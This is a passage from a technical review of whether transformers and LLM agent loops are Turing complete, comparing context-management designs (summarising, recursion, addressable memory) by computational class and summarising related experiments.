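Cui and colleagues surveyed 14 papers that claim universality for transformers or are often read as proving it. The context window grows in all 14. In 11 papers it must hold the input and everything the model writes, in two it must hold the input, and in one it must be as large as the memory the computation needs. Only two of the 14 keep the precision constant. Cui and colleagues also found two other papers that keep the transformer fixed, both written or co-written by Schuurmans.

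They note that his 2023 paper offers experimental evidence that a real model gets every step right, but no constructive proof of how a transformer does so. This is accurate, but it is a weak objection because the 29 checks already establish the result for that model.

Their paper builds on *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), a blog post that Hessameddin Akhlaghpour later revised. The revised version examines 16 papers. By Akhlaghpour's count, five wrongly claim that their model is Turing complete, eight describe universal models that differ from transformers in critical ways, and three make no such claim but are easy to misread as making it. (One paper falls into two groups, and another presents no model.) Akhlaghpour concluded that, as of October 2024, nobody had shown that the standard transformer is Turing complete.

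Akhlaghpour disagrees with Cui and his co-authors about what a transformer is. In the first version of the post, Akhlaghpour argued that a finite automaton can simulate any transformer because a transformer's window has a maximum length, but withdrew this argument after learning that the architecture sets no maximum. The same weights can process a text of any length. In the revised post, Akhlaghpour also treats higher precision as an implementation choice, like moving to a computer with more memory.

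In a footnote on their poster, Cui and colleagues respond to the point about windows. They accept that a longer window usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, but they count the window as a property of the model because a model that works at one length may not work reliably at a longer one.

This response does not fully answer the objection, because it uses a fact about reliability to settle a definition that matters for computability. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about chain of thought uses the same weights for every length, so "a family of different models" describes it less well than it describes a family of circuits. But a company that offers a model does set a maximum window, and some software must decide what the model reads when the text exceeds it, so the fixed-system regime is the right one for questions about deployed systems.

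Cui and colleagues call on researchers to state which regime they assume, to study the model and the context manager together, and to report resource budgets and learnability, not just Turing completeness. Their main support is a proof that changing only the context manager can change what the same model can compute.

### Untrained networks that pass the same test

Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the power to decoding itself. After showing that Llama 4 can apply all 1,857 rules of the universal Lag system, they examined whether training contributed to this ability.

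They created networks with random weights and froze them. They used three kinds:

- attention networks with eight heads, which work like the attention layers of a language model
- recurrent networks, which read symbols one at a time and update an internal state
- "meta networks", which adjust the weights of a small linear network while they read

A random network has no connection to the symbols of the Lag system, so the researchers gave it a codebook, a list of one vector per symbol. The frozen network reads the vectors for two symbols and produces an output vector, which the software rounds to the nearest vector in the codebook. The researchers built the codebook by training two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, until the frozen network produced the right output for every rule.

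They repeated this with 30 random initialisations of each kind of network. Once the vectors had 64 numbers, every run succeeded, some after as few as 1,000 training steps. Some kinds also succeeded with shorter vectors, but each kind had a minimum size. The researchers conclude from this that "training does not give rise to computational expressiveness". They think training improves programmability, meaning that it becomes easier to find a prompt that makes the model carry out a wanted computation.

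The codebook does part of the computing. The encoder turns each symbol into a vector without information about the other symbol, so it cannot apply a rule that depends on both. The random network has to combine the two vectors.

But the random weights contain no information about the rules, so everything specific to the 1,857 rules must be in the codebook. The codebook has plenty of room for this, since it contains 16,000 numbers, 64 for each of 250 symbols (the 249 of the Lag system and one that marks the end of an output). Each rule picks one of 249 symbols, which takes about 8 bits, so the outputs of all the rules fit into about 15,000 bits. The codebook is closer to a computer's program, and the random network is closer to its processor.

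*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a similar experiment. The researchers trained only the input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors into scores for tokens. They left everything in between random. The resulting models reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks. But the input and output layers are normally part of a language model, and the researchers generally had to train both. If those layers count as part of the model, the networks that Lewandowski and colleagues tested are only partly untrained.

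Lewandowski and colleagues use the term "generalized decoding" for the Lag system's way of moving the window, which reads from the front of the string. If the model can also add more than one token per step, they call it "extended decoding."

Generalized and ordinary decoding are equivalent as long as the whole text fits into the window, but universality requires texts that do not fit. For those texts, ordinary decoding with a sliding window gives only a finite automaton. Generalized decoding needs software that stores the whole string, moves the window and returns each output to the model much later, so it is an external feedback loop. In the notation of Cui and colleagues, it is one possible choice of C.

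The loop is very simple. It contains no parser, dictionary or arithmetic, and it appends tokens to a text as ordinary chatbot software does. Lewandowski and colleagues stress that the system has no external memory beyond the string. Their result shows that a language model needs very little help to become universal, but it still needs an unbounded string that the software stores outside the context window.

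Other researchers have reported that language models cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that, because their proofs show the models are universal computers, these failures come from not finding the right prompt rather than from inherent computational limits.

This holds only in a weak sense. The proof covers a model in a loop with an unbounded string, while tests of reasoning usually give the model a single context window. The string must also contain an encoded algorithm for the task, so someone must already know how to solve the problem. A clerk with unlimited paper who can look up entries in a 15-line table is universal in the same sense, whether or not the clerk can plan a journey. The computation may also take far too many steps, and the researchers acknowledge that computational complexity limits what anyone can get from a model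 in practice.

The random networks show that the inference is weak. If a small random network with a suitable codebook and Llama 4 both pass the test for universality, the test cannot explain why only Llama 4 can answer a question in English. Every difference that matters to a user falls under programmability, which the paper gives no way to measure.

The result does refute one kind of pessimism, the view that the architecture of language models rules out general computation even with unlimited memory.

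### A proof that one transformer is not enough

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a loop removes some limits of a single transformer. The transformer in the proof has fixed weights and rounds every number to q decimal places, but it has no maximum window, so it can attend to the whole input and everything it has written. The argument that a fixed window makes a model a finite automaton does not apply, because the text it can consult keeps growing.

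They prove that no such transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with an unlimited chain of thought. The sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on illustrate the idea, because each has a different answer. The proof finds two of these sums that the model cannot tell apart:

1. The transformer represents the distance between two tokens by sines and cosines of angles that grow with the distance. Because of the rounding, only finitely many angles are possible, and the pattern repeats exactly after some number of positions, C. The model therefore represents the distances d and d + C in the same way.
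2. Take a very long sum and a second one with C more copies of "+1". Every token of the shorter sum has a counterpart in the longer one at what is, for the model, the same distance. Only the extra copies could make a difference.
3. Attention gives each token a weight, which is the exponential of its score divided by the total of all the exponentials. If the exponentials for the extra copies round to zero, these copies have no influence. If they do not, so many identical tokens contribute to the total that it exceeds the largest number the format allows. The model's arithmetic treats anything divided by such a total as zero, so all the weights vanish, in both sums.
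4. The model's internal state at the last position is therefore the same for both sums in every layer, and the model writes the same next token. The argument then applies again with that token added. By repetition, the entire chain of thought and the final answer are identical, so at least one answer is wrong.

With six decimal places, the sums in this proof can need about 6 × 10^18 copies of "+1" for each layer of the model, so the proof does not explain why real models get ordinary sums wrong. Its third step also depends on one specific convention for how the number format handles overflow.

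Exact arithmetic would not remove every obstacle, because attention still takes averages. In a text of n tokens, each token's weight in the average is at most a constant times 1/n. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing any one token except the last changes the output scores of a model with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. For a one-layer model and a million tokens, that is a millionth of the constant. But changing one digit in a sum changes the correct answer, however long the sum is.

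The theorem that an infinite-precision transformer is not universal holds only under further conditions. One version requires confidence, meaning that at every step the chosen token's score must exceed all the others by a fixed margin. For long inputs, the difference that one digit makes is too small to overcome this margin. But greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token however small its lead, so this version does not apply to it.

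The other version drops the margin and makes a statement about training. The probability that training produces a transformer that is correct on every input is zero if two assumptions hold:

- The training procedure spreads its results continuously over the possible weights, so that no exact setting has a positive probability.
- The model may use only a limited number of different chains of thought for each input. For tasks in which changing one token can change the answer, this number must grow more slowly than roughly the square root of the input length.

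Qiao and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable. The second is more restrictive because it excludes models that can reason in many different ways. They leave open whether an infinite-precision transformer can be universal without any assumptions. Their theorems do not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's positive result, which assumes idealised attention that can single out one token in a text of any length.

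The second half of the paper puts finite-precision transformers into a loop, which the researchers call an agent. The agent's memory holds a Turing machine's tape as text, with a marked block showing the head position and current state. In each cycle, a decision transformer reads the memory and determines whether the machine has stopped. If it has not, a search tool extracts the marked block and the symbols next to it. An execution transformer writes an updated version of this short piece, and a replacement tool puts it back into the memory. The paper proves that for every Turing machine, some agent of this kind gives the same output whenever the machine stops.

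The agent avoids the problem with long sums because its execution transformer only receives a short piece of text. The tools are simple and the same for every Turing machine, so the rules of a particular machine are stored in the execution transformer's weights. The transformer has a unit for each combination of state and symbol, so it again serves as a finite table.

Two details limit the comparison with other results. The agent does not have a fixed window because its decision transformer reads the entire memory in every cycle, although this transformer only has to detect one special symbol. The proof also sets the weights by hand, whereas Schuurmans, and separately Lewandowski and colleagues, tested models that companies had already trained.

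### Where the parties agree and differ

All sides agree that universal computation needs something that can grow without limit. Those who build universal systems also agree that a model can supply the rules and that the rules can form a small, finite table. The sides differ mainly in what they hold fixed and what they count as part of the model.

| Source | What stays fixed | What can grow | Conclusion |
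|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans | Weights and window | A dictionary outside the model | The model is a finite automaton alone and universal with the dictionary |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Weights and window | The string that the model reads from the front | Universality belongs to decoding, even before training |
| Cui and colleagues | Weights, window and precision | The text that the context manager stores | The power depends heavily on the context manager |
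| Akhlaghpour | Weights | The window and, if necessary, the precision | As of October 2024, no proof for the standard transformer |
| Qiao and colleagues | Weights and precision | The window, and in an agent the memory | One finite-precision transformer is not universal, but an agent can be |

Part of the disagreement is therefore over whether to define "decoding" to include reading from the front of an unbounded string, or to count that string as part of the machinery. The theorems are compatible with both descriptions, so the definition determines whether universality is attributed to decoding or to the machinery.

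We can answer this by replacing one part of the system at a time. The system remains universal if we replace the model with a lookup table that has the right rows. Replacing the memory with a sliding window that permanently drops old text, however, makes the system a finite automaton, no matter how good the model is. For universality, the memory and the rule for reading it matter more than which model supplies the table. The model contributes the ability to pick up such a table from a prompt, with no change to its weights.

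The substantive disagreement is about what to conclude when a model fails at a task. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the failure to the prompt, because some prompt that works must exist. Cui and colleagues think computability can't settle the question, because a model may be unable to learn or use a solution even if the task is computable. Deciding between these views would require measuring how hard it is to find a working prompt and how many calls that prompt needs. The universality proofs put no bound on how hard the prompt is to find.

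## How does the design of the loop change what the system can compute?

Every loop needs a rule for what goes into the next prompt once the text outgrows the context window. *MarkovSim* (2026) lists four common methods. Truncation keeps only a recent part of the text. Summarisation replaces old text with the model's own shorter account. Decomposition splits the task among separate contexts that pass each other only results. External memory stores text outside the context until a later step retrieves it. Theorists have worked out what close relatives of all four can compute, and have also analysed the Lag-system design, in which the model reads from the front of its text and writes at the back.

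What a loop can compute depends partly on whether the model's context window grows with the input. Cui and colleagues and Viriyasuthee keep the window fixed, so long inputs do not fit. With a fixed window, summarising gives a finite automaton and recursive calls give a pushdown automaton. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) lets the window grow, and summarising then gives all of PSPACE and recursive calls give all of EXPTIME. The paper requires S(n), the number of tokens the model may read at once when the input has n tokens, to be at least n, so the input always fits. The model's weights stay the same at every length, but the precision of its arithmetic grows to about log S(n) bits.

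### Keep one growing text

The simplest design appends everything to one context. According to *MEMENTO* (2026), most agents work this way, following a pattern called ReAct in which the model alternates between thoughts and actions, and the software adds each thought, action and observation to the context. If the context window is fixed, the system is a finite automaton once old tokens start to drop out.

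If the loop only appends to its context, the window size limits the running time, because a window of S tokens can hold at most S written tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about chain of thought that such a loop can solve every problem in TIME(S) and, up to logarithmic factors, none outside TIME(S²). With windows of polynomial size, it again solves exactly the problems in P.

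This design wastes space. Simulating a Turing machine for a million steps on a 1,000-cell tape requires a context of about a million tokens, although the tape would fit into about a thousand.

### Summarise and discard

In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the software appends tokens until the text reaches N − 1 tokens, where N is the window size. The software then puts a summary instruction in front of the first N − 1 tokens, and the model replaces them with a single token. A longer summary of fixed length would work the same way.

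Suppose N is 5 and the task is to find the parity of 1011001. The model replaces the first four bits, 1011, with "odd". The text is now "odd 0 0 1", which again has four tokens, so the model replaces it with "even". This is correct because the string has four 1s.

The window holds everything the system retains about the bits it has already read. A machine with room for N tokens and a fixed amount of workspace can therefore imitate the system without rereading the input. Since N is a constant, this machine is a finite automaton, so it cannot recognise inputs of the form x#x or check binary addition when the inputs can be arbitrarily long.

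When the window can grow, a loop that summarises needs a much smaller window than one that keeps a single growing text. The model simulates a Turing machine by writing one token per step, as in the chain-of-thought proof. From time to time it writes out the current tape, with the machine's state and head position, and the software discards everything older. In Yang and colleagues' construction, the model starts from a summary of L tokens that covers the tape, simulates 2L steps, and then writes a new summary. The context holds at most about 4L tokens (the old summary, the 2L steps and the new summary), and the model writes about 1.5 tokens for each simulated step. If each cell takes one token, a run of a billion steps on 1,000 cells needs a window of about 4,000 tokens instead of a billion.

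Summarising therefore lets the loop solve any problem in SPACE(S), the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about S cells of tape. If the window grows polynomially with the input, this class is PSPACE. No design that keeps everything in a single context can solve more, because a Turing machine can simulate it with only enough tape to store that context and do the model's arithmetic.

So the two papers agree that a summarising system has about as much memory as its window has tokens. Its memory is constant if the window's size is constant, and grows like n² if the window does.

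Both results concern the best possible summaries, but real summaries lose information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem "summarization drift". After enough rounds of summarizing, the history becomes generic and loses its unusual details. The paper recommends keeping the raw records in an external store as well.

### Read from the front, append at the back

In the Lag-system design, the window stays at the front of the text, the model's output goes to the back, and the software then deletes the first token. Cui and colleagues allow a simple controller that can store a queue of tokens, move the window and append tokens, but cannot run general algorithms. They prove that a fixed model in this loop, even with a window of two tokens, has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape length is limited to a constant multiple of its input length.

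One example is checking whether the two sides of ab#ab are equal. A signal starts at a marker after the last letter and moves one place left on each pass through the string. It crosses out the last letter, b, and carries a copy of it past the # until it meets a letter that isn't crossed out, which is the b on the left-hand side. The two match, so the signal crosses out the second b, continues round the queue to the end marker and starts again with a. The string stays the same length because crossing out a letter replaces one symbol with another. The method is slow, taking about n³/2 model calls for a string of n symbols, or half a billion when n is 1,000.

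Viriyasuthee gives an example of why this kind of bookkeeping matters to agents. Suppose there are n jobs, each with steps A, B and C, where B means waiting for an outside service. An agent that repeats the cycle A, B, C waits n times. An agent that does every A, starts every B and then does every C can wait for all the jobs at once, but it has to make sure that it does each step the same number of times. A machine with linear memory can check this for every n, but a finite automaton or a pushdown automaton cannot.

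A loop with linear memory is still not universal. If the model appends at most one token for each token the software deletes, the text never gets longer than the input. With V symbols there are only V^n texts of length n, so a run on n symbols must stop or start repeating itself within about V^n steps. Complexity theorists have proved that some computable problems need more than linear memory.

The universal Lag system that Schuurmans and colleagues built appends two tokens at some steps. The second token adds a cell whenever the simulated machine runs out of tape, so the tape has no maximum length.

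The two output tokens can come from separate calls. Cui and colleagues sketch a controller that calls the model twice on the same pair of input tokens, with a different control token in front each time, and deletes the front of the queue only after the second call. The model still writes one token per call, and the extra power comes from a controller that sometimes adds more text than it removes.

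### Call a fresh copy for each subproblem

Yang and colleagues call a model that can call itself a *recursive model*. The software keeps a stack of texts, and the model reads only the top one. When the model writes a call, the software sets the current text aside and starts a new one that contains only the subproblem. When the model finishes and writes a return, the software deletes the subproblem's text and appends only the answer to the text below it. A variant also gives every call a copy of the original problem.

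PENCIL, a method that the same three researchers published in 2025 with David McAllester, also has the model open subproblems, and the software deletes the reasoning for each one once its answer is ready. But PENCIL keeps the unfinished work in the window while the model solves the subproblem, whereas a recursive model stores that work outside the window. PENCIL is therefore still a single-context design and cannot go beyond SPACE(S).

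Viriyasuthee analyses agents that split each task into a limited number of subtasks and cannot revise a task they have finished. With a fixed-size context window, such an agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton whose stack holds the waiting tasks.

Checking brackets shows the equivalence. In this illustrative scheme, each copy of the model reads one symbol:

- If the symbol is a closing bracket or the end of the input, the copy returns it.
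- If the symbol is an opening bracket, the copy calls a new copy for whatever comes inside the brackets. That call must return a closing bracket. The copy then calls another one for whatever comes afterwards and passes its answer on.

The brackets balance if the original copy returns "end". Checking (()) takes five copies, one for each bracket and one for the end. Each copy makes at most two calls, so its text stays short however long the input is. The stack of waiting copies keeps track of the open brackets.

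An agent that can create several subtasks and decide later which one to pursue is equivalent to a nondeterministic pushdown automaton, which is somewhat stronger than a deterministic one. Viriyasuthee puts Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning as branches, in this group. Agents equivalent to either kind of automaton cannot recognise x#x.

Viriyasuthee also classifies ReAct as a deterministic pushdown system. This classification is correct only if the software sets parent tasks aside while the agent works on subtasks. ReAct agents that append everything to one context, as *MEMENTO* describes them, are finite automata when the window is fixed.

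If each call has a window that grows to at most S tokens, and calls can nest only to a constant depth, the system holds a constant number of texts at once, so it stays within SPACE(S). Yang and colleagues prove that two levels are enough to reach SPACE(S). The inner copy of the model simulates some steps and returns a new call containing a summary, and the outer copy launches that call. This is a form of summarising, so in principle methods that allow only one level of calls can compute no more than summarising can.

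If the window size S grows with the input and calls can nest to any depth, a recursive model can solve every problem in TIME(2^O(S)), where 2^O(S) means 2 to the power of some constant times S. For polynomial windows, this class is EXPTIME.

### How recursive questions reach exponential time

Suppose a Turing machine runs for 2^S steps. A window of S tokens cannot hold a record of the whole run, and may not even have room for the tape. But it can hold the number of any step or cell, because a number up to 2^S has only about S binary digits. In Yang and colleagues' proof, the model answers questions about what state the machine is in at time t, where its head is, and what cell p contains, without ever writing out the tape.

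To find the content of cell p at time t, it proceeds as follows:

1. If t is 0, the answer is the input symbol in cell p, or a blank.
2. Otherwise, the model calls a fresh copy to find out where the head was at time t − 1.
3. If the head was on another cell, cell p has not changed since then, so the model asks a fresh copy for the content of cell p at time t − 1.
4. If the head was on cell p, the model asks for the state and the symbol under the head at time t − 1, looks up the machine's rule, and returns the symbol that the machine wrote.

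The model answers questions about the state and the head the same way. Each leads to questions about an earlier time, until the model reaches time 0, where it gets the answers from the input.

The universal machine U15,2 provides a short example. It starts on an empty tape, in state A on cell 0. In its first three steps, it writes 0 and moves right, writes 1 and moves right, then writes 0 and moves left. To find the content of cell 1 at time 3, the model first determines where the head was at time 2. It was on cell 2, so cell 1 has not changed since time 2. The model then determines where the head was at time 1. It was on cell 1, in state B, reading a 0. The rule for state B and symbol 0 writes a 1, so cell 1 contains a 1 at time 3.

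Each context holds the input, one question and a few short answers, for a total of n tokens plus a constant times log T in a run of T steps. A run of 2^1,000 steps adds only a few thousand binary digits to the input. But the stack of unanswered questions can be as deep as the run is long.

Yang and colleagues give a second proof, based on two-player games. To decide whether the player to move can win, the model calls a fresh copy of itself for each possible next position, and each copy returns only "win" or "lose". A single position fits into the window even if a game can last exponentially many moves. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1981 that computations with this structure, using S cells for each position, solve exactly the problems in TIME(2^O(S)).

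A stack gives so much less power in Viriyasuthee's analysis because each stacked text has a fixed maximum size. A fixed window allows only finitely many texts, so each one acts like a single stack symbol, and the agent reads its input once. A window of S tokens allows exponentially many texts, each of which can include the whole input. Similarly, in classical theory, an ordinary pushdown automaton recognises only context-free languages, but Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that one with an extra tape of S cells solves exactly the problems in TIME(2^O(S)), as long as S is at least log n.

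When context windows are polynomial in size, deep recursion can solve problems that a single growing text cannot, because EXPTIME is provably larger than P. Its advantage over summarising depends on the unproved assumption that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE. Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that recursion "strictly surpasses" every single-sequence method, but in the main text they describe its gap over summarising only as widely believed to be strict.

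### Richer controllers

The controller of a recursive model handles only calls and returns. Real agents also have software that parses outputs, adds instructions, runs tools and chooses between several models. Yang and colleagues prove that none of these additions extends what the system can compute if every call stores at most L symbols and the models and tools need at most exponential time and about L cells of memory.

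The proof builds a table of answers to every possible call. Each call receives at most L symbols, so there are at most exponentially many possible inputs. A Turing machine can list them all and fill in the table in rounds, looking up existing answers when one call depends on another. Each entry changes at most once, from empty to filled, so the process ends after exponentially many rounds. Any problem the agent can solve is therefore in TIME(2^O(L)), which the simple recursive model already reaches.

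The theorem assumes that every model and tool is a function that always gives the same output for the same input. A dictionary that an agent can write to and read from later breaks this assumption, because what it returns depends on what the agent stored. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents with persistent memory, and doesn't contradict the proof that a fixed model with an unlimited dictionary is universal.

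### Read and write an addressable memory

The dictionary in Schuurmans (2023) is the clearest case of addressable memory. It makes a model with a fixed context window computationally universal, because the model can overwrite any cell and return to it later. Each step of the simulated Turing machine takes one model call.

Viriyasuthee reaches universality without letting the agent rewrite its history. The software gives every task a tag, called a reference, and the agent can retrieve the latest result stored under a matching reference. Combined with the stack of subtasks, this is enough to simulate a Turing machine. The stack of parent tasks holds the tape to the left of the head, and the stored results hold the tape to the right, with one reference per cell. The agent moves right by opening a new subtask whose reference is one higher and retrieving the symbol stored for that cell. It moves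 left by finishing the subtask and returning to the parent.

The references must come from an unlimited supply, and the software must keep track of them. If the agent could look things up only with queries composed from its finite context, there would be finitely many possible queries. All the answers would then fit in a single finite text that the agent could carry, and it would be no stronger than a pushdown automaton. According to Viriyasuthee, ordinary document retrieval has this limit.

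In *Neural Paging*, Chen and Liu (2026) borrow the idea of paging from operating systems, which move blocks of data between fast and slow memory. The language model does the reasoning, and a small separate network decides which blocks of text to keep in the context window, remove or fetch. Their universality theorem assumes that the system can fetch a block by its exact address, which they distinguish from the approximate search by meaning that many agents use. If a search returns a similar block instead of the right one, the simulation of the Turing machine fails.

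The paper also claims to reduce the operations needed for a task of N tokens from about N² to about N·K², where K is the size of the window. These formulas aren't directly comparable because, for each new token, the first counts only attention to earlier tokens, while the second counts recomputing attention across the whole window. Taken as written, they show a saving only on tasks of more than K² tokens, which is ten billion for a window of 100,000. Counting both the first way gives N² against N·K, a saving for every task longer than the window. Chen and Liu point out that any method with a bounded window gets this same saving, even one that just drops old text.

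The result depends on whether the right blocks are in the window. If a task needs five blocks in rotation and the window has room for four, the system has to keep fetching blocks it has just removed, which operating-system designers call thrashing. Chen and Liu tested their bounds only on artificial sequences of memory requests, not on a working agent.

### Memory saves repeated work

Memory can save many calls even when it doesn't let the system solve more problems. For example, each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive model that computes the 30th by calling copies of itself for the 29th and 28th, and so on down to the 0th and 1st, makes about 2.7 million calls because it keeps recomputing the same smaller numbers. If it stores its results, it computes each of the 31 values only once.

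Viriyasuthee proves a general version for tasks with N steps in which each step needs the results of all the earlier ones. An agent with subtasks but no references takes on the order of 2^N operations, while an agent with references takes on the order of N² log N. For N = 30, ignoring constant factors, that is about a billion operations compared with about 4,400.

*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (Sung, Hartmann and Zhou, 2026) extends PENCIL with commands for reading from and writing to a memory. One task was the knapsack problem, in which the model picks the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The recursive solution can take on the order of 2^N steps for N items without memory, but takes on the order of N times the weight limit with it. In the worked solutions the researchers generated for training, the version with memory was slightly longer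 for small problems but became shorter at around seven items.

Memory did not help on every task. The standard algorithm for finding shortest paths in a graph already computes each value only once per round, so there was no repeated work to avoid. The memory commands tripled the number of calls and doubled the number of tokens.

Sung and colleagues write that external memory does not fundamentally change the class of problems PENCIL can solve. This is true if the window can grow as much as a problem requires, because PENCIL is then already universal. If the window is fixed, however, adding addressable memory turns the system from a finite automaton into a universal computer.

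### The designs compared

In the table, S stands for a window that grows with the input and is always large enough to hold it. The theorems do not name least-to-most prompting or cascades, so the places of these methods in the table are based on how they work.

| Design | Fixed window | Window of S tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One growing text, including least-to-most prompting | Finite automaton | At least TIME(S), at most about TIME(S²) |
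| Summarise and discard | Finite automaton | SPACE(S) |
| Read from the front, append at most one token per step | Linear space | A window of two tokens is already enough |
| Read from the front, append two tokens at some steps | Universal | Universal |
| Fresh copies, nested to a constant depth | Finite automaton | SPACE(S) |
| Fresh copies, nested to any depth | Pushdown automaton | TIME(2^O(S)) |
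| Addressable memory | Universal | Universal |
| Deferral cascade | Finite automaton | P, if S is polynomial |
| Cascade as a probabilistic program | Depends on the program, up to universal | Depends on the program, up to universal |

A cascade, as Dohan and colleagues define it, can implement any of the other designs because its program may contain loops, recursion and storage. Khot and colleagues' Decomposed Prompting belongs with the designs that call fresh copies of the model, since a prompt can call itself on smaller pieces of a problem. When it reverses a list by repeatedly splitting it in half, the recursion depth grows only logarithmically with the list's length.

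### What no design buys

Recursion cannot shrink a call's context below the text that the call has to read. If the answer is in one sentence of a long document, as in "needle in a haystack" tests, some call has to receive that sentence. Yang and colleagues note that recursion helps only if the relevant text is in the active context or the model has another way to retrieve it.

Recursion also does not reduce the total work. In the proof with questions about cells, the same questions recur many times. Yang and colleagues' bound on the number of calls grows like 4^T for a machine that runs for T steps, which is about a trillion for T = 20. Storing the answers reduces the number of calls to roughly the scale of the original run, but the memory then has to hold a correspondingly large table.

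However the loop is designed, a problem that takes exponentially many steps also takes exponentially many model calls, because the computation in each call is polynomial in the size of the window. Suppose a problem requires 2^100 elementary steps and one call could do 10^15 of them. The system would still need more than 10^15 calls, which would take about 40,000 years at a thousand calls per second.

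## Do loops solve harder problems in practice?

The proofs about loops assume that the model gets every step right and that the system can make as many calls as it needs. Neither assumption holds in experiments, so researchers compare a model in a loop with a model that answers on its own. In tests from 2025 and 2026, loops helped a great deal on long inputs and long calculations, and little or not at all on short ones. In several of these tests, the researchers also trained the model to work in the loop, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the loop itself.

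### What models manage in a single call

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested twelve models without any loop. Their benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks, and in many of them the model has to work out by hand what an abstract machine does with a short input. The tasks are grouped into levels by the machine they involve, from finite automata up to Turing machines, an ordering called the Chomsky hierarchy.

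In one task, the model receives the rules of a machine that checks for palindromes and the input "abba". It must report how many steps the machine takes, which state it stops in, and the number of marks of each of two kinds it leaves on the tape. The answer counts only if all four parts are correct. Each model had one call per task, with no tools and no worked examples.

| Tasks solved | Finite automaton | Deterministic pushdown | Nondeterministic pushdown | Linear memory | Turing machine |
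|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 10.3% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |

No model solved more than 28% of the tasks overall. Dong and colleagues conclude that performance is "strictly stratified" by the hierarchy, but their results don't support "strictly", because GPT-5 did three times as well on Turing machines as on deterministic pushdown automata. Each level has only 15 to 29 tasks, so a single task moves a score by three to seven percentage points.

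The benchmark's scores cannot place a model on a level of the hierarchy, because every input is finite. For example, GPT-5 scored 25% on finite automata, but this doesn't show that it is weaker than a finite automaton, since it made mistakes in carrying out rules it could have followed. Likewise, the experiments below measure how often a system succeeds and how quickly its success rate falls as problems grow, but they don't identify its computational class.

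Dong and colleagues blame inefficiency rather than an absolute limit, because drawing more samples kept improving the scores. But o3 took between 21 and 77 seconds on average, depending on the level, while an ordinary program solved each kind of task in under a thousandth of a second. The percentages come from twelve models, all dating from 2025 or earlier.

### One operator at a time

The simplest test of a loop is to give the same model the same problem with and without it. Qiao and colleagues did this with 1,300 arithmetic expressions of 1 to 30 operators, alongside their proof that agents are universal. Without the loop, the model received the whole expression and could write out reasoning of any length within one response. With it, the loop reduced the expression one operator at a time.

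To evaluate 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3, one call to the model picks the operator to apply next, here the minus sign. A simple tool extracts 5 − 1, a second call returns 4, and another tool puts the 4 back into the expression, leaving 2 + 2 × 4 + 3. The cycle repeats until one number remains. The tools don't do arithmetic, choose operators or give feedback on whether a result is right.

On expressions with 30 operators, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it made no difference or lowered accuracy. A 30-operator expression takes about 60 calls, and one bad call is enough to make the answer wrong. If each call were independently correct 99.5% of the time, about 74% of these runs would give the right answer. The loop helps only when a single response does worse than that, which happens only when the expression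 is long.

The failures of GLM-4.5-Air across all lengths show what the loop changed:

| Cause of failure | One response | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of operations or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
| Response cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |
| All failures out of 1,300 | 352 | 216 |

The loop removed almost two thirds of the mathematical mistakes but added a new source of error, because the model can break the required format on every extra call. Qiao and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, not a large benchmark, which is fair because two of the models have only 8 billion weights and every problem was simple enough for a pocket calculator.

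### Keeping the prompt outside the model

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025) describes a much more ambitious loop. The software stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session, which keeps its variables between commands, instead of putting the prompt in the model's context. The model receives only a short description, such as the prompt's length and how to access it, and writes code to examine the text. The software runs the code and adds a shortened version of the printed result to the model's context.

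The code can also call a language model on any piece of the prompt, including from inside a `for` loop, and store the answers in variables. The run ends when the code assigns a final answer to a variable. The software then returns that variable's content, which may be longer than any single response the model could write. In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered its calls.

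Any system that can run Python is trivially universal, so the experiments test only how well the model uses it.

In one run, the task was to find who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth anniversary of a festival described as being named after a vegetable stew with fish. The prompt contained 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times GPT-5's 272,000-token context window.

1. GPT-5 wrote code that searched all the documents for keywords. Some came from the question, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant". Others came from what the model already knew, such as "dinengdeng", a stew from the northern Philippines, and "La Union", a province there.
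2. The search turned up a promising passage in one document. GPT-5 passed it to another call, which returned a name, and the code stored the name in a variable.
3. GPT-5 sent the article to a further call to confirm the year, the anniversary and the winner. One last call cut the winner's full name down to first and last name. The answer was correct.

The run cost about eight cents because almost none of the 8.3 million tokens reached a model. Keyword search filtered out most of the text, which worked only because the answer was in one place and could be found with a well-guessed keyword.

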